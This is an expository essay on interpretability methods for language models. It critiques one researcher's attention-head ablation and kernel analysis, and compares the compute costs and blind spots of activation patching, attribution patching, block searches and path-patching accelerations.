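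$$\cos^2\frac{v_i - w_i}{2} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \cos v_i \cos w_i + \sin v_i \sin w_i\right)$$

This is an inner product between two lists of three features: a constant, a cosine and a sine. Multiplying five such factors gives $3^5 = 243$ features, including products such as $\sin v_1 \sin v_2$. The kernel can therefore capture combinations of values that a weighted sum of the original five cannot.

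### The results and Pan's reading

Removing the chosen heads from Llama's layer 9 raised the correct token's probability from 0.0266 to 0.0335, while removing the chosen heads from Qwen's layer 7 lowered it. Pan therefore described the Llama heads as a circuit that suppresses interference and the Qwen heads as a hub for recall, and presented this as a basic difference between the two architectures.

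The heads' causal scores and kernel scores were almost uncorrelated (about −0.04). According to Pan, the kernel was picking up structure that linear probes cannot detect, which would explain why its ranking of the heads was so weakly related to the causal ranking.

### Would suppression raise the probability this much?

Llama's gain was 0.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the starting value. The model still gave more than 96% of the probability to other tokens, so it hardly recalled the fact either before or after the heads were removed.

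A low starting probability also allows a simpler explanation. Suppose, as an invented case, that Llama gives one wrong token a probability of 0.60 and the removed heads had been supporting that token. Without them its probability falls to 0.50, and the remaining tokens share the difference in proportion to what they already had. The correct token then rises from 0.0266 to

$$0.0266 \times \frac{1 - 0.50}{1 - 0.60} \approx 0.033$$

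which is almost exactly the measured change. These heads would have been promoting a wrong answer, and would never have acted on the correct one. General damage that makes the model less confident in its favourite token could have the same effect.

Measuring logits would help distinguish these explanations. If the heads suppress the correct answer directly, removing them should raise its logit relative to those of a broad set of unrelated tokens. If they support a wrong answer, most of the change should be in that answer's logit. The weight test that Wang and colleagues applied to the negative name movers in GPT-2 small would also help.

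The experiment also needs a comparison with other heads. Removing many random sets of the same number of heads from layer 9 would show how often the probability rises by 0.007 or more by chance. For Qwen, the same comparison would show whether the chosen heads matter more than others, since removing almost any useful heads can reduce a correct answer's probability. Both tests should include facts that the models know, as Choe and colleagues' tests did.

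Even a large and selective effect would leave the heads' role uncertain. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) examines a larger Qwen model doing arithmetic with clock times. Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds of prompt. Task information could be read from the selected heads' activations, and restoring the leading head's activation at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage.

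Quirke tested that head, which looked like a good candidate for carrying the instruction to add, by moving its activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt. The log-probability of the addition prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but a control that moved the activation between prompts requesting the same operation produced a larger rise of 1.338. The head apparently carries broad context from the prompt, with no sign of a specific instruction to add.

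A similar experiment could test Pan's reading. If a Llama head suppresses the retrieved fact, moving its activation from a prompt about France into one about Italy should lower the model's score for "Paris" specifically. The controls would move activations between prompts with the same answer, and insert random changes of the same size. The failures in Quirke show that a head can have an effect when removed and carry a readable signal without having a transferable role. They don't show that heads with transferable roles are rare, because Quirke ran the full set of such controls in only about 8 of 15 combinations of model and task.

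### What a correlation near zero can mean

Pan's correlation of −0.04 doesn't show whether the two measures accurately capture unrelated properties or one of them produces only random numbers, because the correlation would be near zero in either case.

The correlation is also imprecise, because one layer contains few heads. If it covers all 32 heads in Llama's layer 9, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.38 to 0.31. For Qwen's 12 heads, it would run from −0.60 to 0.55. The result is compatible with a moderate relationship in either direction.

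Unreliable scores would pull the correlation further towards zero. Reliability here means the correlation between scores computed from two independent samples of prompts. If $r$ is the true correlation and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the reliabilities of the two measures, the expected observed correlation is roughly

$$r\sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$$

With a true correlation of 0.6 and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, that comes to only 0.18.

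To test this, a researcher can split the prompts in half and calculate the kernel scores separately on each half. The scores are mostly noise if the halves disagree, while agreement means the kernel measures something stable, though it might have nothing to do with recall. A more demanding test is whether adding kernel scores to the causal scores improves predictions of what happens on new prompts when the researcher removes pairs of heads. An improvement would be evidence that the kernel contributes information about the mechanism.

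Another useful control is to run Pan's last few steps on a copy of Llama with random weights, which would show how much structure the probe and the kernel produce when the model has learned nothing. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a simple probe uses activations from a randomly initialised language model to predict whether 300 film reviews are positive, with better-than-chance accuracy. The paper acknowledges that this kind of control is a minimal test, but a fidelity matrix that looked the same for the trained and randomised models could not be evidence of a recall mechanism.

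### Comparing different features from different heads

The kernel compares the values from head A and head B in order, starting with the first value from each. But Pan's classifier selected the five values separately for each head, so the first value may not represent the same thing in both.

Changing only the order of the values can greatly change the fidelity. Suppose head A has the values (1, −1, 1, −1, 0) and head B has (−1, 1, −1, 1, 0). In this order, four pairs differ by 2 and the fidelity is $\cos^8(1) \approx 0.007$. Sorting both lists first would make them identical and give a fidelity of 1.

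Choosing the same five positions in every head would not fully solve the problem, because a head's internal values have no fixed coordinate system. A researcher can rotate a head's 64 values by changing the weights that produce them, then reverse the rotation in the weights that write the head's output to the residual stream. The model's output stays exactly the same, but every internal value may change. In this Llama model, each group of four heads shares the weights that produce these values, so heads in one group have to rotate together, but different groups can rotate independently. Fidelities between heads in different groups can therefore change even though the model's output does not.

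One check, then, is to apply random rotations of this kind and recompute the matrix. If the pattern of similar and dissimilar heads changes with each rotation, it comes from the choice of coordinates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists random rotations of a representation among the controls that are easy to construct for neural networks.

The researcher could reasonably fix this in two ways. One is to compare the heads' outputs in the residual stream, where they share coordinates, using the same directions for all heads. The other is to keep separate features for each head and use the kernel only within a head, to measure how similar its activations are on different prompts. Two heads would then count as similar if they group the prompts in similar ways, without matching one head's features to the other's.

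### The linear filter before the kernel

Logistic regression is a linear probe, so the kernel was applied to values that a linear probe had already selected for being informative. Those values are therefore a poor example of information that linear probes can't detect.

The filter may also have removed the structure that Pan wanted to find. For example, two activation values might each be 1 or −1, always with the same sign in one kind of prompt and always with opposite signs in another. Each value is positive half the time in both kinds, so no weighted sum can separate the two kinds, and logistic regression would give no basis for keeping either value. The kernel could separate the prompts through the product of the two sines, but only if the filter kept both values.

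Pan's claim is fairer if it means that the kernel might detect nonlinear combinations of the five remaining values. To test this, a researcher could train a linear classifier and a kernel classifier on those values and compare their accuracy on held-out prompts. Repeating the comparison with values chosen for high variance, without using the prompt labels, would show how much the linear filter had removed.

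Thomos and Andronikos made a related comparison on data about network attacks. Their best quantum circuits were 0.4 to 1.0 percentage points more accurate than logistic regression on the same inputs, but a classical classifier using the circuits' kernel was 0.5 to 1.9 points more accurate than the circuits. Attention heads may behave differently, but this example shows why the comparison needs both a linear baseline and a classical version of the kernel.

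### One layer in each model

Pan contrasts the two architectures using one layer from each model. Layer 9 is a little past the middle of Llama, while layer 7 is about a quarter of the way through Qwen. If both models retrieve facts early and suppress competing answers later, these layers would differ even though the models work in the same way. Heads with opposite effects can also share a layer, as the name movers and negative name movers do in layer 10 of GPT-2 small.

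Training is another possible cause, because Pan used an instruction-tuned Qwen model and a base Llama model. Both companies have released both types at these sizes, so a researcher could test all four. Removing heads from every layer of each model, not only the selected one, would then show whether suppression is characteristic of Llama or only of the layer Pan examined.

A claim about architectures would still require testing several models from each family, with the same prompts and the same rule for selecting layers, because models in one family can differ. Choe and colleagues tested 17 models and found that blocking early MLP layers impaired recall in Llama-3.1-8B, as it did in most GPT models. In Llama-3.2-3B, blocking early attention layers had a clearer effect than blocking early MLP layers.

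### What the division of labour still illustrates

Pan could not have learned from the coarse stage whether the heads in layer 9 help or hinder recall, because a layer with a high recovery score can still contain heads that work against the correct answer. Only intervening on the heads raised the possibility that they hinder it, which is worth following up regardless of the kernel's merits.

After the layer sweep selects one layer of 16, Pan's fine stage makes a second selection, using logistic regression to keep five of a Llama head's 64 values. The kernel cannot recover anything discarded at either step. The two selections can fail independently. A researcher who rejects the kernel analysis could still use Pan's layer scores and study the same heads through their attention patterns and weights, but anyone who doubts the choice of layer 9 would have to start again from the sweep.

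## What the pipeline costs compared with a full sweep

Discarding most of a model's layers is a risk worth taking only if it saves enough work. Compute is usually measured in forward passes, where one pass is one run of the model on one prompt, because every patch needs its own run.

### Counting forward passes

Suppose a model has $L$ layers, each with $m$ fine components such as heads or neurons, and the researcher keeps $k$ layers after the coarse stage. For one prompt pair, a full sweep patches every component once:

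$$C_{\text{full}} = Lm$$

The pipeline patches each layer once, then every component in the layers it keeps:

$$C_{\text{pipeline}} = L + km$$

The saving $S$ is the first cost divided by the second, and its formula is easier to read upside down:

$$\frac{1}{S} = \frac{L + km}{Lm} = \frac{1}{m} + \frac{k}{L}$$

Both terms on the right are positive, so $1/S$ is greater than $k/L$, and $S$ is less than $L/k$. A researcher who keeps 2 layers of 12 therefore reduces the number of passes by less than a factor of 6, however many components each layer holds. $S$ is also less than $m$, because the layer sweep alone takes $L$ passes.

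For the heads of GPT-2 small with $k = 2$, a full sweep takes 12 × 12 = 144 passes and the pipeline takes 12 + 2 × 12 = 36, a quarter as many. Other cases are listed below.

| Components | L | m | k | Full sweep | Pipeline | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, heads | 12 | 12 | 2 | 144 | 36 | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 small, neurons | 12 | 3,072 | 2 | 36,864 | 6,156 | 6.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, heads | 48 | 25 | 2 | 1,200 | 98 | 12.2 |
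| Llama-3.2-1B, heads | 16 | 32 | 1 | 512 | 48 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, heads | 28 | 12 | 1 | 336 | 40 | 8.4 |

The last two rows use Pan's models and single selected layers, and show how many passes the search would take if the fine stage patched every head in the layer. Keeping one of Qwen's 28 layers reduces the number of passes by less than a factor of 12, rather than 28, because the layer sweep alone takes 28 of the 40 passes.

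The saving shrinks quickly as $k$ grows. In Wang and colleagues' circuit for GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads, name movers and negative name movers occupy layers 7 to 11. The pipeline takes 72 passes if it keeps those five layers, half as many as a full sweep, and it saves nothing if it keeps 11.

These counts exclude the clean and corrupted runs, which both designs require. Both counts scale with the number of prompt pairs, so 100 pairs would take 14,400 passes for a full sweep of GPT-2 small's heads and 3,600 for the pipeline. Either is practical for a model that small, so saving compute is a weak reason to skip layers if a researcher doesn't want to study components finer than heads.

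The limit of $L/k$ applies to single components, but the pipeline can save more when testing connections between them. GPT-2 small has 66 pairs of layers and 144 pairs of heads between the layers in each pair, so a full sweep would test 9,504 connections from one head to another in a later layer. With two selected layers, the pipeline would need 12 patches to locate them and 144 to test the connections between them. The total of 156 is about 61 times fewer, but the pipeline would not test any connection involving the other ten layers.

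### A large model and a long prompt

*AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that Chinchilla 70B, a Google DeepMind language model, has 2.7 billion neuron positions on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron separately at each token. At an assumed ten passes a second, a full sweep would take more than eight years per prompt pair. Sweeping only one of the model's 80 layers would still mean patching about 34 million positions, which would take about 39 days per prompt pair, far too long to be practical.

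The researcher could also narrow the search by token. Patching each layer's MLP output at each token takes 80 × 1,024 = 81,920 passes. One layer at one token contains about 33,000 neurons, so patching those individually brings the total to about 115,000 passes, or a little over three hours at the same speed. A full sweep takes more than 20,000 times as many passes. The reduction comes from using groups much smaller than a layer.

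### Searching in blocks

Kramár and colleagues tested a method they call Blocks, which divides the components into groups of a fixed size, patches each group as a whole, and then patches components one at a time, starting with the group that had the largest effect. With $N$ components, groups of size $B$ and $k$ groups worth opening, the cost is

$$C(B) = \frac{N}{B} + kB$$

Large blocks make the second term expensive because the researcher has to patch many irrelevant components inside each one. Small blocks make the first term expensive because there are so many of them. If $k$ stays fixed, setting the derivative to zero gives the best size and its cost:

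$$B^{*} = \sqrt{N/k}, \qquad C(B^{*}) = 2\sqrt{Nk}$$

For GPT-2 small's 144 heads with $k = 2$, the best block size is about 8.5 heads, and the search takes about 34 passes. Searching by whole layers of 12 heads takes 36 passes, so layers are already close to the best size. For Chinchilla with $k = 1$, the best block size is about 52,000 neuron positions, which is why the groups of 33,000 worked so much better than groups of 34 million.

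In practice $k$ depends on which components share a block. Kramár and colleagues assign them at random. Suppose a behaviour depends on six heads of GPT-2 small, all in the same two layers. Searching by layer takes 36 passes. If the researcher instead assigns the 144 heads to 12 random blocks, the six heads will land in about five blocks on average, and the search will take about 71 passes. If the six heads are in six different layers, the layer search takes 84 passes, while the random blocks still take about 71. The more the behaviour is concentrated in a few layers, the better layers work as blocks.

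Hierarchical search nests small blocks inside larger ones, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a single block size. The researcher patches the largest blocks, splits the one with the biggest effect, and then keeps splitting whichever remaining block looks most promising until the search reaches single components. If exactly one of Chinchilla's 2.7 billion neuron positions mattered, repeated halving would find it after 32 splits at two passes each, or 64 passes in total.

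That figure assumes that the effect of a group reveals what is inside it. The assumption behind these methods is that effects approximately add, so that for a set of components $\eta$,

$$I(\eta) \approx \sum_{n \in \eta} I(n)$$

where $I$ is the change in the output measure when the researcher patches the set or the single component. But even when effects add exactly, a component that raises the measure by 0.5 and one that lowers it by 0.5 give their block a score of zero, and the search may never open it. A layer containing both name movers and negative name movers is a block of this kind.

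Additivity can also fail, for example when two heads are redundant. Corrupting either head alone has no effect, so a full sweep would score both at zero. Corrupting a block that contains both gives a high score, so the coarse measurement detects an effect that the full sweep misses.

Kramár and colleagues also tested random subsets. Each component enters a subset with probability $p$, the researcher patches the subset as a whole, and after many subsets the estimate for component $n$ is

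$$\hat{I}(n) = \text{mean effect of subsets with } n - \text{mean effect of subsets without } n$$

If components do not interact, this estimate is right on average. If they interact in pairs, its bias is $p$ times the sum of the component's interactions, so smaller subsets reduce it. The method suits large sets of prompts because each subset can use a new prompt pair, whereas block and hierarchical searches must repeat every patch on every pair.

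### Estimating every effect from one gradient

All these searches still need a forward pass for every group or component they test. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching* (2022), proposed a way to estimate all the effects at once. The method, attribution patching, uses the gradient of the output measure $M$, which gives the rate at which $M$ changes as each activation changes. A single backward pass through the model computes this rate for every activation. The estimated effect of patching a clean value into the corrupted run is

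$$\Delta M \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})^{\top} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\right|_{a = a_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

If an activation is 2.0 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the clean run, and $M$ rises by 0.8 for each unit of the activation, the estimate is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. A head outputs many numbers, so the researcher multiplies each difference by its own gradient and adds the results. For noising, the two runs swap places in the formula.

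The researcher needs one clean forward pass, one corrupted forward pass and one backward pass. After that, the estimate for any component takes only subtraction, multiplication and addition. Nanda estimates that a backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the total is about four forward passes, whether the model has 144 components or 2.7 billion.

For GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, patching each of the 1,200 heads at each position takes 120,000 forward passes, about 30,000 times the compute of attribution patching. Nanda calls this comparison somewhat unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch whole layers before heads and whole heads before single positions. Patching 48 layers, then the 50 heads in two of them, then five of those heads at each position would take 598 passes. That is still about 150 times the compute of attribution patching, which would also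 cover the heads in the other 46 layers.

The estimates for the heads in a layer also add up to the estimate for all of them together, so one run gives the researcher both a layer profile and a ranking of heads. Adding absolute values instead would keep heads with opposing effects from cancelling out. Estimates from different layers cannot be added this way, because part of a head's effect on the output passes through later layers.

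The method's weakness is that it relies on a linear approximation of the model around one run. Nanda found the approximation decent for small components such as head outputs and bad for large ones such as the residual stream. Patching the whole stream can move it so far from its starting point that the gradient no longer describes the model's behaviour. Normalisation, which rescales the stream before each block, makes the problem worse. Nanda recommends holding the scaling factor fixed when computing the gradient, and Kramár and colleagues think this would probably help most with residual-stream patches.

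### How the estimate misses components

If an unimportant component has a high estimate, a researcher wastes one forward pass patching it to check, but they may never check an important component with a low estimate. Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of these false negatives and corrected for each.

Saturated attention can cause the problem. If the researcher changes only one key, the vector that determines how strongly a token attracts attention, the weight on that token follows an S-shaped curve as its score changes. Suppose the score is 6 in the clean run, giving a weight of 0.998, and the corrupted key would lower the score to −2, giving a weight of 0.119. The true change in weight is −0.88. But the curve is almost flat at a score of 6, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the straight-line estimate is 0.0025 × (−8) = −0.02, less than a fortieth of the real change.

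The correction is to calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for what happens afterwards:

$$\hat{I} = (A_{\text{patched}} - A_{\text{clean}})^{\top} \frac{\partial M}{\partial A}$$

In this formula, $A$ is the set of attention weights that the patch affects. Calculating the patched weights for every query and key in the model takes less compute than two forward passes.

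The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later components. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the true total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is 90% too low.

For this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's contribution to zero. They then combine the absolute values of the estimates:

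$$\hat{c} = \frac{1}{L-1} \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} |\hat{I}_{\ell}|$$

Here $\hat{I}_{\ell}$ is the estimate with layer $\ell$ blocked. They call this GradDrop. In the example, suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.01. The combined score is (1.00 + 0 + 0.10) / 11 = 0.10, ten times the original estimate. This matches the true total only because of the numbers chosen here. The aim is to move the component up the ranking so that the researcher will patch it.

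GradDrop needs $L$ extra backward passes, or about half that many if the researcher reuses intermediate results. For GPT-2 XL, 48 backward passes take about as much compute as 96 forward passes, which is roughly what the two-layer pipeline in the table uses for heads alone.

Kramár and colleagues examined the three neurons in Pythia-12B, the largest model they tested, whose estimates GradDrop had corrected most. In two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, as expected if direct and indirect effects cancel. The third had no direct effect, so it must have a different explanation, perhaps cancellation between two indirect routes.

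### What it costs to find the components that matter

Kramár and colleagues call the method with both corrections AtP\*. To compare it with the alternatives, they counted the forward passes needed to find and confirm the $K$ components with the largest true effects. For each method, they computed the estimates, then patched components one at a time, from the largest estimated effect to the smallest, until they had patched all $K$. The count includes both steps. A perfect ranking would take $K$ passes.

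A single badly ranked component can greatly worsen a method's result on this measure. Suppose a method places nine of the ten most important neurons in its first 12 and the other one at position 4,000. Finding all ten takes 4,000 patches, while finding nine takes 12. Kramár and colleagues therefore also reported the compute needed to find 90% of the top components.

The tests used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One test ranked individual neurons on a prompt that gave Barcelona as the city and asked for the country, with corrupted values taken from a matching prompt about Beijing. Another ranked the queries, keys, values and outputs of attention heads on a "Mary and John" prompt. Further tests used a pair of unrelated text passages and two larger sets of prompts.

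Plain attribution patching found the important components with less compute than any method that did not use gradients. Of those methods, patching in blocks, hierarchical search and random subsets all used less compute than patching components in random order. The corrections to attribution patching reduced compute further. This advantage was smaller when the team required only 90% of the top components, which suggests that the remaining false negatives were a small minority. The gradient methods kept most of their advantage on the unrelated passages, so their success did not depend on a carefully matched pair.

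Cancellation varied between prompts, so GradDrop helped less when the team averaged over many prompts. They recommend the full method for a single prompt pair. For a large set of pairs, they recommend only the attention correction for heads and plain attribution patching for neurons. They did not test whole layers.

The comparison used patching effects as ground truth, so it measures how well a ranking predicts patching results, not whether the highest-ranked components form a complete mechanism. If later components compensate for a missing one, patching can understate the missing component's importance, and an accurate estimate of the patching effect will too.

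### A limit on what the search could have missed

After checking the top-ranked components, a researcher still needs to know whether any of the rest are important. Kramár and colleagues test this by patching random subsets of the remaining components.

The check on each remaining component uses the same difference between averages as the random-subset search. A large difference suggests that the component was missed. A small difference, measured over enough subsets, limits how large the component's effect could be. A t-test gives an upper bound on each effect, and the reported bound is the highest across all the remaining components.

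They applied the test to everything outside the top 1,024 components at confidence levels of 90%, 99% and 99.9%. In one case with a large false negative, the bound settled near that component's true effect fairly early, while in a case without one it kept falling as they added samples. Relative to the compute needed to check the top components, the test took much less compute for a large set of prompts than for a single pair.

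The bound depends on effects being roughly additive and applies to one component at a time, so two redundant heads could both appear unimportant. The test does not require gradients, so a researcher who selected layers by patching could apply it to the heads in the discarded layers.

### Averaging gradients along a path

Later methods reduce the saturation error by taking the gradient at several points. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) uses one of them, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), to find the edges, or connections between heads or MLP blocks, through which a model answers a single question. EAP-IG estimates the effect of corrupting what passes along each edge.

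EAP-IG mixes the input vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts in different proportions, computes the gradient for each mixture, and averages the gradients:

$$\Delta M \approx (a_{\text{clean}} - a_{\text{corrupted}})^{\top}\, \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \left.\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\right|_{z_j}, \qquad z_j = z_{\text{corrupted}} + \frac{j}{n}(z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corrupted}})$$

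In the formula, $a$ is the value that travels along the edge, $z$ is the input, and $n$ is the number of points.

The earlier attention example shows why this helps. Taking the slope of the S-shaped curve only at the clean score of 6 gave an estimated change of 0.02 in size, against a true change of 0.88. With four points at scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6, the average slope is about 0.094, and multiplying by the distance of 8 gives 0.75. In a real model, the attention scores may not be evenly spaced like these, even though the points are evenly spaced between the two inputs.

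The extra gradients add computation in proportion to the number of points, but not to the number of edges. For questions from an astronomy exam, Wu and Barez measured average times of 4.3 seconds with 5 points, 9.5 seconds with 20 and 237.5 seconds with 1,000. These times include testing the circuits as well as finding them.

More points did not produce better circuits. In GPT-2 small, a 1,000-edge circuit built from gradient scores on one "Mary and John" prompt recovered less than half of the model's performance on average. A circuit of the same size built from scores averaged over many prompts recovered about 65%. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 386,713 edges, circuits built from gradient scores on the astronomy questions needed about 100,000 edges to do better than randomly chosen ones.

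Wu and Barez blame both gradient noise and interactions between edges. Measuring each edge's effect more accurately, even by patching it exactly, would not solve the problem of interactions.

Their remedy is to use gradient scores to generate candidate circuits. They write nine paraphrases of the question, compute scores for each, build ten circuits and run all ten on the original question. They keep the one whose output is closest to the full model's. On multiple-choice exam questions, a circuit of 5,000 edges (1.3% of the total) scored 0.6 on average, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means that the circuit's output was at least as far from the full model's as the model's own output on the corrupted question was. The basic method needed 200,000 edges to reach the same score.

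Choosing the best of ten circuits could produce a good score by luck, so Wu and Barez also tested the best of ten random circuits on the astronomy questions. That score stayed near 0.2 until the circuits had more than 50,000 edges, which shows that the gradients did contain useful information about which edges to keep. However, a single set of gradient scores was too imprecise to pick out a small faithful circuit, even though one existed. The search with nine paraphrases took 132 seconds per question.

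Exact edge patching is much slower than EAP-IG and its simpler predecessor, EAP. ACDC, an automated method from 2023, starts from the whole graph and removes edges whose patching effect falls below a threshold. For one "Mary and John" prompt in GPT-2 Large, ACDC took about 18,000 seconds (five hours) on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. EAP-IG and EAP took less than 10 seconds, so ACDC was at least 1,800 times slower. Wu and Barez attribute the difference to ACDC's two forward passes per edge, and even GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges. ACDC can still be practical for a researcher who wants one circuit in an old model, but not for explaining answers to thousands of different questions.

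### Pruning heads before path patching

Researchers can also keep exact patching and shorten the list of components to patch. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) does this for path patching with Accelerated Path Patching. The method resembles the loose gradient filter that Gu and colleagues applied to edges, but its filter comes from pruning, which removes parts of a model to make it smaller and reduce the compute it needs.

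The pruning method builds on FLAP, an algorithm that scores heads from the size of their weights and activations. FLAP needs only a few forward passes, but it tends to remove heads that matter for one particular task. The modified version therefore scores the difference between each head's activations on the clean and corrupted prompts. A head that responds only to the clean pattern gets a high score.

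The second version has the opposite weakness. A previous-token head always attends to the token before the current one, so it behaves similarly on both prompts and gets a low score even if the circuit depends on it. Andersen and colleagues keep every head that either version selects, then run path patching only on those heads.

The experiments covered two GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models on five tasks. The filter removed about 56% of the heads on average. The complete method used between 59.63% and 93.27% fewer floating-point operations than path patching on all heads, a 2.45- to 14.87-fold reduction.

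The computation saved (93%) exceeds the share of heads removed (56%) because path patching tests pairs of heads, working backwards from each important head to the earlier ones that influence it. The amount of computation therefore grows roughly with the number of receiving heads times the number of sending heads. If both fall to 44% of their original number, the computation falls to 0.44² ≈ 0.19 of what it was, a saving of 81%. The saving can be larger if the search also finds fewer important heads, since each one requires its own search.

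The accelerated method gives up some completeness for speed. On average, it found 52% to 78% of the heads that ordinary path patching found, depending on the task. Its circuits recovered an average of 70.4% of the model's performance, compared with 76.0% for those found by ordinary path patching.

On the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 Large, path patching on the full model found a circuit of 193 heads that recovered 92.6% of the performance. The accelerated method filters heads before patching, and the filter kept only 53% of that circuit, which accounts for most of the heads the method missed. The method found 92 heads, all of them in the original circuit, and recovered 68.3% of the performance.

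Missing heads do not always mean a worse circuit. On the task of predicting a pronoun from a name, the accelerated method found 23 heads in GPT-2 Large that recovered 79.7% of the performance, while ordinary path patching found 73 that recovered 73.9%. The larger set is therefore an imperfect standard, and a researcher has to run the smaller circuit to see how well it performs.

### When cost decides what gets studied

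The compute needed for patching can limit which components a study ranks. In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) investigated why language models make mistakes when closing several parentheses in a line of code, using seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. They built circuits by activation patching to compare with their own method, but searched only attention heads and kept every MLP block intact, because patching the neurons as well would have taken too much compute.

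Their main method, which did not use patching, multiplied the output of each head and neuron by the model's output weights to see which tokens it promoted directly. To reduce the number of neurons, they kept only those whose fixed output vectors had a closing-parenthesis token among the 50 most promoted or 50 most suppressed tokens. This filter uses only the weights, so it needs no forward passes.

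Rai and colleagues then strengthened the heads that most reliably promoted the right number of parentheses. In GPT-2 XL, strengthening the top ten heads raised accuracy from 0% to about 100% on prompts that needed three or four closing parentheses. Choosing heads by their patching effects also worked well in models with more than a billion parameters, but not in most of the smaller ones.

The rankings differ partly because a direct measurement can find only components that write to the answer, while patching can also find those that prepare information for them. But a head with an important intermediate role may be a poor choice for strengthening. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten heads from the direct ranking gave about 100% accuracy. Also strengthening five circuit heads that act at earlier tokens reduced it to 4%. The direct measurement took less compute and was better for changing the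 model's answer, but a researcher who wanted the full mechanism would still need the heads it missed.

### When a layer search still pays

Gradient methods have removed much of the original reason to search layers first. A researcher who wants to rank heads or neurons can estimate every effect with about as much compute as four forward passes, then patch the best candidates directly. Searching layers first would save little compute and could exclude important heads or neurons.

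A layer search still makes sense when the detailed analysis takes a lot of time that gradients cannot reduce. Let $c$ be the time needed to analyse one layer and $p$ the time needed for one patched run. Analysing every layer takes $Lc$, and the pipeline takes $Lp + kc$. If $c$ is much larger than $p$, the pipeline is faster by a factor of almost exactly $L/k$. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to study the heads in one layer of GPT-2 small. Studying all 12 layers would take 120 hours, while studying two takes 20 hours plus the short time needed to patch 12 layers. This roughly sixfold saving matters much more for weeks of someone's work than it would for a computation that takes seconds.

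Training also adds work, because distributed alignment search has to learn a subspace at each site it tests, and a sparse autoencoder has to learn features from many activations. Patching an autoencoder's features afterwards can take relatively little compute because most are zero on any given token. Kramár and colleagues cite autoencoders with 10 to 20 active features per token for an MLP block of 500 neurons, which leaves 20 to 50 times fewer components to patch. But the autoencoder has to be trained first, and a layer sweep can show which layer to train it on. The sweep saves no training if suitable autoencoders already exist for every layer.

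Exact patching is also the better choice for layers. Gradient estimates are least reliable for large components, and a layer sweep needs so few forward passes that approximating it saves little. Kramár and colleagues likewise say that their method would bring no benefit when patching large components on short prompts. On a long prompt, a sweep over every layer and token can take a lot of compute. For that case, they suggest searching in blocks for a single prompt pair and using random subsets for a larger set of pairs.

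A researcher can combine the two designs. For GPT-2 XL, 48 patched runs give an exact score for every layer's attention output, and attribution patching adds estimates for all 1,200 heads with the compute of about four more runs. The most useful heads to check are those with high estimates in layers that scored low. Patching one of them takes a single forward pass per prompt pair, and a large effect would show that the layer ranking had missed something important.

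## How the pipeline misses distributed circuits

Studying only two layers of a twelve-layer model saves time only if those two produce most of the behaviour. A layer sweep checks this by patching one layer at a time, which works well when a few layers each have a large effect on their own. When the computation is spread across many layers, or when one layer can compensate for another, the sweep can give low scores to layers that the behaviour depends on.

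These false negatives arise in four main ways. In the examples below, performance is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and each patch replaces what a layer adds to the residual stream. The noising score is the performance lost, and the denoising score is the performance recovered.

### Redundancy and joint necessity

Suppose a head in layer 4 and a head in layer 9 can each copy the right name to the output, and one copy is enough. Noising either layer alone gives a score of 0, while denoising either one gives 1. A researcher could still find them with a noising sweep that patches layers 4 to 9 as one block, but would then have to rule out the four irrelevant layers in between.

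If the behaviour needs both layers, the scores are the other way round: 1 for noising either layer and 0 for denoising it.

Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 promotes "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompts are random words. Denoising the head has no effect, because the second word is still wrong, while denoising the neuron restores the answer completely. A researcher who only denoised would select layer 1 and not learn how "Nobel" reached the position of "Peace". Noising identifies the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words.

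Patching can also restore the answer without testing the whole circuit. In this model, a researcher can restore it by patching two connections, from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron, because the head then passes the right information on by itself. To keep the answer while corrupting everything else, the researcher has to leave three connections clean, including the one from the head to the neuron.

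### Diffusion and cancellation

If a model has 20 layers that each contribute 0.05 of the performance, a threshold of 0.1 selects none of them, even though together they account for all of it. Selecting the top three instead recovers only 0.15, and sampling error probably determines which three are selected. Changing the patching direction doesn't help, because the contributions are additive.

Patching five layers at a time raises the score to 0.25, which is above the threshold. But all four blocks get that score, so the researcher still has no reason to prefer one part of the network. The researcher can also patch layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, and so on. If recovery rises linearly, the layers contribute equally and the researcher shouldn't select only a few of them.

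Patching whole layers can miss heads whose effects cancel. If one head in a layer contributes +0.6 and another contributes −0.6, the layer scores 0 in both directions, and only patching the heads separately reveals them. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains heads with opposing effects of this kind. Averaging over prompts can also hide a layer that adds 0.6 on half of them and subtracts 0.6 on the rest, so it helps to check the scores for individual prompts.

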